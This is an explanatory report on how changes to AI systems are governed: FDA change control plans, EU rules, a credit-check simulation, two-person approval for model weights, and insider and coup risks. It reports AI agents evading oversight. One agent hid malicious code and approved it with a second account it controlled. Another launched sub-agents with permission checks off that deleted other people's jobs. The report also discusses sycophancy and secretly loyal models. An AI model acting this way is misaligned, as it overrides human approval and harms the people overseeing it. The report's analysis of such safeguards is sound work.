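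In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to contentious prompts, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec. The two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and postponed or rejected others. Asking people to judge answers is probably more informative than asking them to endorse principles, because almost everyone favours fairness in the abstract but may object to what it requires in practice.

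In 2023 Meta also worked with Stanford University on a forum in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. The forum was advisory, and Meta's staff continued to write the detailed standards.

In all of these exercises, participants could influence a rule, but the company chose the questions, could ignore the answers, and did not need their agreement to adopt a rule or later reverse it. The trials dealt with everyday behaviour and did not ask people how much risk of a catastrophe they would accept. That would have been a reasonable question for the public, even though few people could judge whether a model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons.

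### The case for revisable definitions

Developers object that nobody can define a danger well before it exists. Anthropic's experience supports them. Its first policy called for a full round of tests every three months. The company found that teams were repeating tests when they should have been improving them, so in 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. A strict rule against loosening commitments would have kept the schedule that led to worse testing. Threats can also prove greater than anyone assumed, as OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face attack. A long consultation at that point would have delayed its new monitoring.

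These examples support adding protections quickly much more than removing them quickly. A company could apply stricter rules immediately, but announce and explain looser ones several months ahead. However, many revisions add some protections and remove others. Anthropic's version 3.0 added public reports and outside review but dropped an unconditional promise to pause. The company and its critics would disagree about whether the result was stricter, so someone independent would have to decide.

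A narrower rule would avoid most of that argument. A developer could promise not to loosen a standard in the few months before a model is due to meet it, unless an outside reviewer agrees. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to persuade the reviewer in May 2025 that stolen weights mattered less than jailbreaks, meet the old standard before releasing Claude Opus 4, or admit that it could not meet it.

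## Medical and credit AI: changes planned and approved in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device often needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) even to improve its product. The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same afterwards. Changes generally require a further submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This works well for a hip implant but badly for software that could learn from new scans. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after release, describes the AI devices on the market as generally locked after authorisation. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026.

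The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. In such a plan, a maker describes future changes to a medical device when it applies to market the device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes later without another submission.

### What the FDA approves

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It keeps the three parts of the FDA's December 2024 edition, which explains each at length.

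The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. The FDA wants only a few, each specific enough to test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or a person will install the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version. All the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. If an update fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and withhold the update. The maker also compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Without the comparison to the original, a series of updates could each pass despite a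 small loss in performance, and the device would slowly get worse.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, then of all the changes together. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows why the second step matters, since each change in it had looked beneficial on its own.

Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker runs the tests and approves each update itself. But it generally needs a new submission to change the plan, so it cannot lower the pass mark without one when an update falls short. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain an injunction. The guidance mentions a plan for restoring an earlier version only as a question for makers to consider, "if applicable".

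### One device, two changes

The FDA's guidance describes a hypothetical program that reads hospital patients' chest X-rays and moves those that may show a misplaced feeding tube to the front of the radiologist's queue. Under its plan, the maker may retrain the model to catch more misplaced tubes and may add compatible X-ray machines. The FDA leaves the targets blank, but the plan might, for example, call for raising the share of misplaced tubes the program catches from 85% to 90%.

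The maker collects new X-rays, sets some aside for testing and retrains the model. If the new version catches 90 of 100 misplaced tubes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 96%. That range includes the old rate, so the result could be luck. If it catches 360 of 400, the interval is about 87% to 93%, which is good evidence of an improvement. The program must also do as well on the new machines as on the old ones. The maker then updates the labelling, records the change and releases the new version without asking the FDA.

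A sensible plan would also limit false alarms, because a program could catch every misplaced tube by flagging every X-ray. In the FDA's example of an intensive care monitor, the maker may retrain the model to reduce false alarms only if the monitor's ability to detect a patient's decline stays within a set margin of the original.

Next, the maker of the feeding-tube program uses the same images to train a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but it needs a new submission because the plan did not include it. Its accuracy alone doesn't show that it is safe, because doctors may respond differently to a suspected collapsed lung, and missing one may cause a different kind of harm.

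Even a planned change can lose its approval if the maker changes the method. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard, so it must go back to the FDA.

Makers have also used these plans for real devices. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease. The retrained version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on data from patients whose scans were not used in training. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups.

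### How many devices have a plan

Most AI devices have no such plan, though researchers disagree on the share. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 among 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7%. The consultancy Innolitics counted 30 among 295 in 2025, about 10%. The last two counts total 58 plans in two years, more than Dabek's team found in three, so the researchers must have used different records or definitions.

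Dabek's team called the low take-up a possible missed opportunity and said the barriers had not been identified. Some makers may not expect to retrain, and others may struggle to specify a change years before they have the data for it.

The public record is also incomplete. Dabek's team looked for a list of changes, a protocol, a notification plan and an impact assessment, and found all four for 72% of the plans. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% notified users through changes to the labelling or instructions, which busy staff could easily miss, and 33% used notices in the software.

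A maker without a suitable plan may have to wait months for clearance to make a significant improvement. Innolitics put the median clearance time for AI devices in 2025 at 142 days, which roughly indicates how much time a plan can save, though some submissions for changes to an existing device may go faster.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned in advance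 and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

The resemblance to the FDA's plan is partly superficial, because the Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems do their own conformity assessment. The company that writes the list of permitted changes therefore also approves it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how detailed the list must be. A provider might write "periodic retraining to maintain accuracy" and argue that it had foreseen almost any update. The FDA could reject such wording before the device went on sale, whereas a European authority might first see it after something had gone wrong. In Europe, medical devices face more outside scrutiny than credit-scoring systems, because independent "notified bodies" oversee changes to them under separate legislation.

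High-risk systems must also record events automatically throughout their lifetime, partly to help identify substantial modifications. These logs would help an investigator work out when a system's behaviour changed. But the Act does not require them to be tamper-evident, and a log of what a system did does not replace a record of who changed it and why.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and other stand-alone systems, the National Law Review reported. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they now take effect on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

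American banks have even less guidance. In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on managing the risks of financial models, and the new version excludes generative AI and AI agents. The regulators said they would ask for public input on AI.

### Why a change to weights is hard to review

Suppose a lender's software flags loan applicants for further checks under a written rule about company ownership. If someone raises the rule's threshold from 25% to 40%, a reviewer can see the edit and a lawyer can judge whether it is correct. If someone retrains the model instead, billions of numbers in its file may change slightly. A computer can list every difference, but no single number represents the ownership threshold, and each number may affect many kinds of answer.

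*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) argues that regulated lenders should keep a model's weights fixed and allow automatic changes only to the "harness", meaning the instructions, the rules for using tools and the way the separate checks fit together. Every change would then be an edit that a supervisor could read, with a cause and a test attached.

The Fibresolve update had a protocol and a test, and any company can keep the old weights file. Akhtyamov therefore goes too far in suggesting that a weight update does not naturally come with a cause, a test, an approver and a way to undo it. But reviewers of new weights have no readable account of what changed, so they have to rely more on tests.

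A readable edit can also have effects that nobody foresees, as xAI found with Grok's revived instructions in July 2025.

### The credit experiment

Akhtyamov tested the idea in a simulation of a compliance check that looked for applicants whose names matched sources such as adverse news reports. The check flagged a match if the ownership stake was at least 25%. Partway through, the rule changed in one of three ways: the threshold rose, some kinds of match stopped counting, or the stake had to be calculated through the whole chain of ownership. With that last change, someone who owned 40% of a holding company that owned 50% of the borrower would have an effective stake of 20%.

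Each new rule made the old check flag too many people. A program proposed edits to repair it, first by adjusting a threshold or removing a type of match. If those edits kept failing, the program replaced the whole ownership check with another from a library.

Every proposal had to pass an admission test on past cases, relabelled under the new rule. Let *b* be the number of errors of the targeted kind that the edit fixes, *c* the number it introduces, and *n* the number of cases in which that kind of error is possible. The improvement is *g* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with estimated variance *v* = (*b* + *c*)/*n*² − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*³. The system admits the edit only if it meets two conditions:

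1. *g* − 1.96√*v* is greater than zero, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance.
2. The edit spoils no more than 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right.

One rejected edit shows why both conditions matter. It made the check ignore formal designations, one of the most serious kinds of match. Among 4,561 applicants who should have been cleared, this removed 287 false alarms and added four, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points that easily met the first condition. But it also made 864 of the 6,696 previously correct decisions (12.9%) wrong, because the check now cleared people it should have flagged. The system later replaced the ownership check, and that edit passed because it reduced false alarms by 26.3 percentage points and made only 0.31% of correct decisions wrong.

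The system recorded each proposal and its result in a hash-chained log before any change went live. Verifying the chain reveals missing or reordered entries. The experiments produced 540 logs with 43,814 records, and all of them passed verification.

Akhtyamov ran the simulation 90 times with the admission test, 90 times with a simpler check that counted only the errors visible in recent cases, and 90 times with the admission test applied to history labelled under the old rule:

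| Version | Edits proposed | Edits admitted | Harmful edits admitted | Runs that ended with more than 10% of flags missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission test | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| Visible errors only | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 |
| Admission test with old labels | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simpler check failed because the analysts reviewed every flagged applicant but only 5% of those the system cleared, so they noticed most false alarms and few missed flags. An edit that stopped the system from flagging people therefore looked like an improvement. In one group of ten runs, the final version missed an average of 79.7% of the people it should have flagged.

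The third row shows how much depends on the labels. The test rejected the correct repair 470 times because it was judged by the old rule. Someone has to translate the new rule into code before the system can adapt to it. That person decides what counts as an error, and if they get the rule wrong, the system will adapt to the wrong rule.

The test could also be too strict. When the ownership rule changed most drastically, the system found the correct repair in only five of ten runs, because random errors pushed that repair over the 0.5% limit. With the limit raised to 1%, the system found it in all ten.

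These results are encouraging but narrow. The data were synthetic, and the simulation contained no language model. A fixed rule with a 2% error rate stood in for the AI agent, a random search proposed the edits, and the library already contained the right repair. As Akhtyamov acknowledges, the zero in the first row is weak evidence, because the cases used to look for harmful edits came from the same history as the admission test cases. The contrast with the simpler check is more informative. The simulation left out human approval, so it did not test whether a hurried employee would approve a bad edit.

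Akhtyamov says the design does not prevent a developer from replacing a model that runs on the developer's servers while the harness stays the same. The lender's decisions might then shift without any change appearing in its log. This gap matters for most companies using commercial AI. A lender would need a pinned model version, fixed settings, saved tool responses and a standard set of prompts to run regularly as a check.

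### Would advance approval work for general-purpose models?

The change plans the FDA approves depend on a product having a narrow intended use. A feeding-tube program does one task, so its maker can list the ways it might improve or fail. People use ChatGPT for medical questions, contracts, code and companionship, so a rule limiting updates to its intended use would exclude almost none.

New abilities are a further problem. In the FDA's example of the intensive care monitor, the maker retrains the model and finds it can now predict a patient's decline before it begins. The maker cannot advertise this ability without a new submission. That gives the FDA some control, because hospitals rely on the claims on a device's label. Users of a general-purpose model, however, try new uses without waiting for the developer to claim the model can handle them.

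The FDA discusses how it might regulate medical devices built on such models in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that sets no policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the paper compares evaluating these devices to examining doctors. Examiners do not test doctors on every case they might meet, and nobody could test a device with open-ended inputs on every possible input. The FDA might instead examine a device's general competence, confirm that competence in realistic conditions and repeat the examination after a change.

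It also asked whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared and would benefit from a lighter process, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release measures only one version, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. That is true, but patients are exposed to any failure found this way. Existing reporting is also a poor basis for closer monitoring. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance.

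Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says that the FDA has offered to accept data gathered after release but has been reluctant to do so in practice. Lenz also objects that the agency does not explain how makers should derive pass marks for devices whose answers vary. This is the harder problem, because without a clear pass mark, a change plan commits the maker to little more than being careful.

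Using another AI model as the judge would make testing cheaper, but it could hide mistakes. Using the same AI judge to select an update and then grade it would be as circular as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update selected by an AI judge.

Advance approval is most promising for narrow products built on general-purpose models, such as a hospital triage tool or a credit check. The regulator can define the product's purpose and test the whole product, including the model. But the product's maker depends on the developer to keep that model available. OpenAI gave three months' notice before shutting down its dated versions of GPT-4o, while the FDA took a median of 142 days to clear an AI device in 2025. A maker whose plan did not cover a new model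 could lose the old one about seven weeks before it could use the replacement. The FDA has asked how makers should detect and evaluate changes by model developers, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency could also require makers to secure longer notice by contract before it authorises their products.

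Asking a regulator to approve a list of changes seems unrealistic for general-purpose models, because the list would be either too vague to restrain the developer or out of date within months. A developer could still adopt parts of this approach by publishing its pass marks before it trains an update, comparing the updated model with several earlier versions and recording the updates that failed. This would not have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. An update should therefore have to pass the published tests, but staff who think the model seems slightly off should still be able to stop its release.

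## Model weights inside AI companies: approval by more than one person

Published pass marks restrain a company only if no employee can release a model that misses them. Multi-party authorisation enforces this in software by requiring approval, usually from two people. The server itself checks for the approvals, unlike in an ordinary review process such as the one someone bypassed at xAI in May 2025.

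### How a request works

Suppose an engineer wants to replace the weights file behind a chatbot with a retrained version. In a well-designed system the engineer has no standing access, meaning no permanent permission to touch the live weights. A thief who steals the engineer's password therefore gets nothing immediately useful. The replacement goes through five steps:

1. The engineer files a request that names the file, the action and the reason, and asks for access for a limited time, say two hours.
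2. A second authorised person reads the request and the test results, then approves or refuses it from a separate account, using a physical security key.
3. The system checks that two different people agreed and that the file is the one they agreed on.
4. It makes the replacement, or opens access for two hours and then closes it.
5. It records every step, including refusals, in a log that neither person can edit.

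The system can check the file by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, with the hash of the approved file. Without this check, an engineer could get approval for a harmless file and swap in another before the system loads it.

The rule also fails if people can bypass it. In a report on protecting model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) warns against a "force submit" feature that pushes code through without approval, and against letting staff edit files directly instead of through the usual tools.

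The log also needs protection, as an accident at Anthropic showed. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters against biological weapons on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the same setting switched off the record of messages the filters would have flagged. Roughly 50,000 people had access without the filters. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. Nothing suggests that anyone meant harm, but an insider could use such a setting to weaken the filters unnoticed.

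### Reading, changing and deploying

"Access to the weights" can mean permission to read them, change them or deploy them. Each permission poses a different risk, so a company should approve each one separately.

Someone who can read the weights can steal them. RAND recommends that even authorised researchers never receive a plain copy. In one of its designs, researchers send code to the server that holds the weights and get back a limited amount of output, perhaps one gigabyte a month. A researcher who used the whole allowance to steal a one-terabyte model would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years. Fifty researchers working together would need 20 months, or less if they took a compressed copy.

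The same limit does almost nothing against tampering, because it restricts only the data that comes out, and a person who alters weights sends data in. RAND's report covers only theft, but it notes that one of its measures, regular comparison with a secured reference copy, could also protect integrity. Since nobody can judge new weights by reading them, the second approver has to rely on a record of who trained the model, on which data, and how it performed in tests.

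Someone with permission to deploy models can do harm without reading or altering any weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, lists models that companies keep for internal use, including versions without safeguards and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The essay is mainly about theft of these models, but an employee could also deploy one publicly, by mistake or on purpose. The file would be genuine and unaltered, so it would pass an integrity check that verified only that the company had made it. Approval therefore has to specify both the file and its permitted use.

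### From two keys to Security Level 5

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, published in 2023, compared "two-party control" to a vault that opens only when two people use their keys. Nobody would have persistent access to critical production systems, and an employee who needed access would give a coworker a business reason and ask for access for a limited time. Anthropic wanted the rule to cover every system used to develop, train, host or deploy an advanced model, and thought that even small AI companies could manage it. At the time, Anthropic was still putting the rule in place itself.

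RAND turned such advice into five security levels after interviewing 32 experts. Each level adds to the one before:

| RAND level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of its rules for people with access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of staff have access, and a log shows which account used it |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attackers | Staff confirm sensitive actions with a hardware key, and nobody can edit the log |
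| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No persistent access; at least two people approve changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Software enforces a delay for review, and hardware protects the logs |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Someone supervises everyone with access, on a completely isolated network |

Level 3 matters most for unilateral changes because it is the first level to deal with insiders. RAND suggests that at this level at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each full copy. The experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought weights could not be secure unless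 the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation among its security measures and said that its first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect. The company's August 2026 Risk Report lists ten controls on the weights, including two-party approval for access and hourly re-authentication for staff with privileged cloud accounts, according to a security practitioner's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten without saying which, so readers cannot tell whether the two-party rule has exceptions.

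*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly Level 3, with some Level 4 measures at Anthropic and less public detail from OpenAI. That rating may be too high, because RAND's definition of Level 3 includes stopping insiders, and Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment excludes sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have many of the controls RAND recommends for Level 3 without being able to promise that they would stop such insiders.

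RAND wrote in 2024 that Level 5 was "currently not possible". A project named after Level 5 has since been trying to work out what such security would involve. A participant who posts as luiscosio explained in January 2026 that the project had drawn up sensitivity labels for a company's weights, training data, tests and deployment settings. Each label determines who may use an item, where it may run, what the company must log and whether two people must approve. This is a sensible way to limit approvals, because people who had to approve everything would soon do so carelessly. The project is also designing very narrow channels for communicating with an isolated model, which luiscosio did not present as practical for current models.

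Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of safety goals, describes a similar effort. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, but it had not focused on the matching physical security. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

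### What a second approver is worth

If 20 people can approve changes to a model, and each has an independent 1% chance of approving a particular bad one, the chance that all 20 would refuse it is 0.99^20, or 81.8%. The chance that at least one would approve it is therefore 18.2%. The chance that exactly one would is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19, or 16.5%, which leaves a 1.7% chance that at least two would. The 1% is invented to illustrate the effect of requiring more than one approval.

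The size of the group matters too. Here are the same sums for the three group sizes in RAND's Level 3:

| People who can approve | Chance that at least one would | Chance that at least two would |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 26.4% |

On these assumptions, a two-person rule with 100 possible approvers is therefore weaker than a one-person rule with 20. The calculation assumes that someone can keep asking members of the group to approve a bad change until enough of them agree. A company can prevent this by having the approval system choose the approvers and treat a refusal as final. If it chooses two approvers at random, the chance that both approve the bad change falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

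A malicious insider is more likely to succeed than the table suggests. If the requester is one of the 20 and their own approval counts as one of the two required, they need only one of the other 19 to agree, which has a 17.4% chance of happening. A company worried about insiders should therefore require two approvals in addition to the requester's own.

The approvers may also influence one another. Suppose there is a 5% chance that everyone defers to the same superior, who wants the bad change. The risk with two approvers is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.017, or 6.6%. Requiring a third would cut the independent part of the risk to 0.1%, but the total would still be 5.1%. After the second approver, adding one who does not answer to that superior reduces the risk much more than adding another who does.

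### Collusion, habit and administrators

Two employees who agree to misuse a model can satisfy any two-person rule. Choosing the second approver from another department makes such collusion harder, and a log that they know they cannot erase may deter them. Neither measure stops two people who don't mind being caught, for instance because they plan to leave the country.

Approving requests out of habit is probably a more common problem. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the permission requests its AI agents made, and paid less attention as the requests multiplied. These users were customers supervising agents, not staff guarding weights, and most of the requests may have deserved approval. But an engineer who sees 40 reasonable requests a day will eventually stop reading them properly. With agents, Anthropic responded by putting most of its engineering effort into restricting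 what they can do, so that fewer decisions depend on a tired person. A company could also send its approvers an occasional fake request with an obvious fault and count how many they catch.

An administrator who can create accounts and add them to the list of approvers can defeat the approval system alone, by acting as both requester and approver. An AI agent tried something similar in July 2026, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved.

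The approval system therefore has to check that approvals come from different people, and separate accounts are weak evidence of that. Companies can give each approver a security key in person. They also need to apply the two-person rule to changes to the list of approvers, the approval software and the log. RAND partly addresses this by treating the code that controls access to the weights as sensitive in itself. Somebody must still set up the system, and a cloud company's staff may control the machines it runs on.

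### Contractors and Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its cyber defence programme and gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at cyberattacks for general release. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people from a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

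At least one of the people who gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the group learned those naming habits from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI.

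Anthropic's August report gives a different account of what is probably the same incident. According to the report, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, the code that lets software use a model. The key gave access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, which matches the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's story. The two accounts are compatible, because the group may have needed both a key and the model's name. Anthropic said that nobody reached its weights or customer data.

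Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned of the access from an outside tip, after the model had been accessible for about two weeks.

Two-party approval for access to weights would not have prevented any of this, because the group used the model without accessing its weights. A second approval would have been more useful earlier, when someone made Mythos Preview reachable from a system that data labellers used, because the approver might have asked why the labellers needed it. A simpler defence would have been to give contractors keys that work only for the models they are assigned.

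Contractors also increase the number of people a company has to trust. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, another company's security chief, who thought that thousands of people at the 40 or so authorised organisations probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen". Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, which did their own vetting.

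Outside safety testers also need access, some of them a great deal, so limiting access to a company's own staff would reduce the risk of theft but make its models harder to check. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list seven risks of letting testers in, including stolen credentials, manipulation of the model and access that outlasts the work. They recommend giving testers the least access the job requires, for a fixed time, but warn that companies already restrict access so much on security grounds that evaluators cannot do their work properly.

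### Changes that AI writes and reviews

The Next Web reported that by August 2026, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems. For many changes, humans now mainly make the request and approve the result. The volume of code makes it difficult to read carefully, and it is tempting to hand the review to another AI model. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, which the company was using heavily for coding, has a section on AI-assisted review of code changes.

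An AI reviewer doesn't tire after many requests, and it may notice faults that a person would miss. But a second copy of the model that wrote the change may share its blind spots, much as 20 people may all defer to one superior. A shared hidden disposition would be worse, since the reviewer might detect a fault and approve the change anyway. A different developer's model would be more independent, though models trained on similar data can still make similar mistakes.

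AI agents can also act outside the permissions that people think they have set, as happened in an incident inside Anthropic. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs, at least some of which belonged to other people. Neither the employee's use of AI nor the extra agents were monitored, so staff found out from the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It says that newer controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

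An agent should therefore have its own identity, separate from that of the employee who started it, and its approval should never count as one of the required approvals. Both approvers should be people for changes to weights, the approval system or its logs. AI review and automatic tests are more useful beforehand, to reduce the number of changes people have to read. For example, the admission test in Akhtyamov's credit simulation left few enough edits for a person to examine one by one.

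Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI models. It calls this "eyes on everything" and aims to achieve it by 1 January 2027. Such records would have helped after the job deletion, but they would reveal an improper change only after someone had made it. The AI that searches them would also need some independence from the AI it monitors.

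### Emergency overrides

When a deployed model is doing harm, waiting for a second approver can let the harm reach more people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the week of the sycophantic GPT-4o. Even if each had opened it only once that week, about 3 million people would have used it in an average hour.

RAND makes little allowance for urgent fixes. It says nobody should be able to bypass approval for security-related code, and at Level 3 it accepts that a security review may cause "a significant delay". At Level 5, staff could not connect outside equipment to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in the service. These priorities make sense against theft, since an outage does not leak weights, but they suit a faulty model less well because the fault continues to affect users during the delay.

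Many companies have an emergency override, often called "break-glass" access, which lets one person act first and justify it afterwards. Suppose an engineer on call finds that a chatbot is recommending dangerous doses of a common drug. The override could let the engineer switch off the feature, or restore a version from a list that two people had approved earlier. It should not let the engineer read the weights, load a new file or edit the log. The system would alert a second authorised person immediately, end the engineer's extra access after an hour, and require someone who was not involved to review the decision the next day.

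The engineer's access should expire without automatically undoing the repair. Undoing the rollback after an hour would bring back the dangerous advice. But a temporary fix that nobody has to revisit can remain for months, like the old instructions behind the job deletion at Anthropic. Requiring two people to confirm or replace the fix by a deadline would avoid both problems.

An attacker might invent an emergency to get one-person control, so the emergency override should allow only a few actions. Restoring an old version can be harmful if that version has a known weakness, so someone has to keep the list of permitted versions current. If engineers use the override every week, it has become the normal way to make changes, so a reviewer should look at how often they use it as well as at each case.

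Some repairs require a new change, such as OpenAI's first edit to GPT-4o's system prompt. For these, a company can keep the two-person rule and pay to have more people on call. If each approver answers within ten minutes 95% of the time, independently of the others, two approvers will both answer in that time about 90% of the time. With three on call, at least two will answer 99.3% of the time. A large AI company can afford a third person, so the need for speed is a fairly weak reason to let one employee release an untested change.

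### What outsiders have checked

Nearly everything the public knows about two-party approval at AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic says it requires two people to approve access to its weights, but no outsider has published a test of the rule, a count of the people who can give approval or a list of the systems it covers. Journalists saw proof of the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic is the only source for the route it later described, the 90-minute response and the statement that nobody reached the weights.

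Outsiders have examined some related safeguards. Early in 2026, a staff member from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Neither review covered approval for access to weights, but both suggest that an outside review of it would find problems.

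According to The Next Web, the trust that can request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports had not requested one by mid-August. Anthropic has promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them deeper access than outside testers usually get.

The law could at least require companies to disclose tampering with model weights, although they can report only what they detect. In a policy proposal from June, Anthropic (2026) counts deliberate, malicious and unauthorised modification of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident", alongside theft.

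A company could test the two-person rule directly at fairly low cost. An outside tester could try to put a harmless, marked file into service without a second person's approval, first from an ordinary engineer's account and then from an administrator's. The company could publish the result along with the number of people who hold each permission, the share of requests that approvers refuse and the number of emergency overrides in the past year. Publishing these figures would do very little to help someone steal the weights.

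## Proposals for changes ordered by a company's own leaders

A two-person rule works less well when the person who wants the change also appoints the approvers. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company wants its chatbot to steer officials away from a bill that would regulate the company, without anyone outside the company knowing. Two loyal managers could approve the training run. If a third manager objected, the chief executive could reassign that manager, and the log would still show the required number of approvals.

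Proposals for preventing such an order rely on people the chief executive can't easily replace, such as outside auditors, customers and independent directors. Many of these proposals come from research on the much larger danger that a few people could use AI to take over a country.

### The argument about coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe that danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They observe that anyone seizing power has needed many helpers, any of whom could refuse. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would remove this check.

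One risk is an AI workforce openly loyal to a leader. In one example, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want the system to have ethical limits too, but managers successfully argue that such limits would harm productivity. The system would then obey harmful orders that broke no law, which might include giving the next model a secret loyalty.

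A model has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to advance one actor's interests without disclosing this. The person most likely to benefit from one is probably an executive at a leading AI company. If AI systems built their own successors, a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to them. A later model might then control weapons for an army that had tested it without finding the loyalty.

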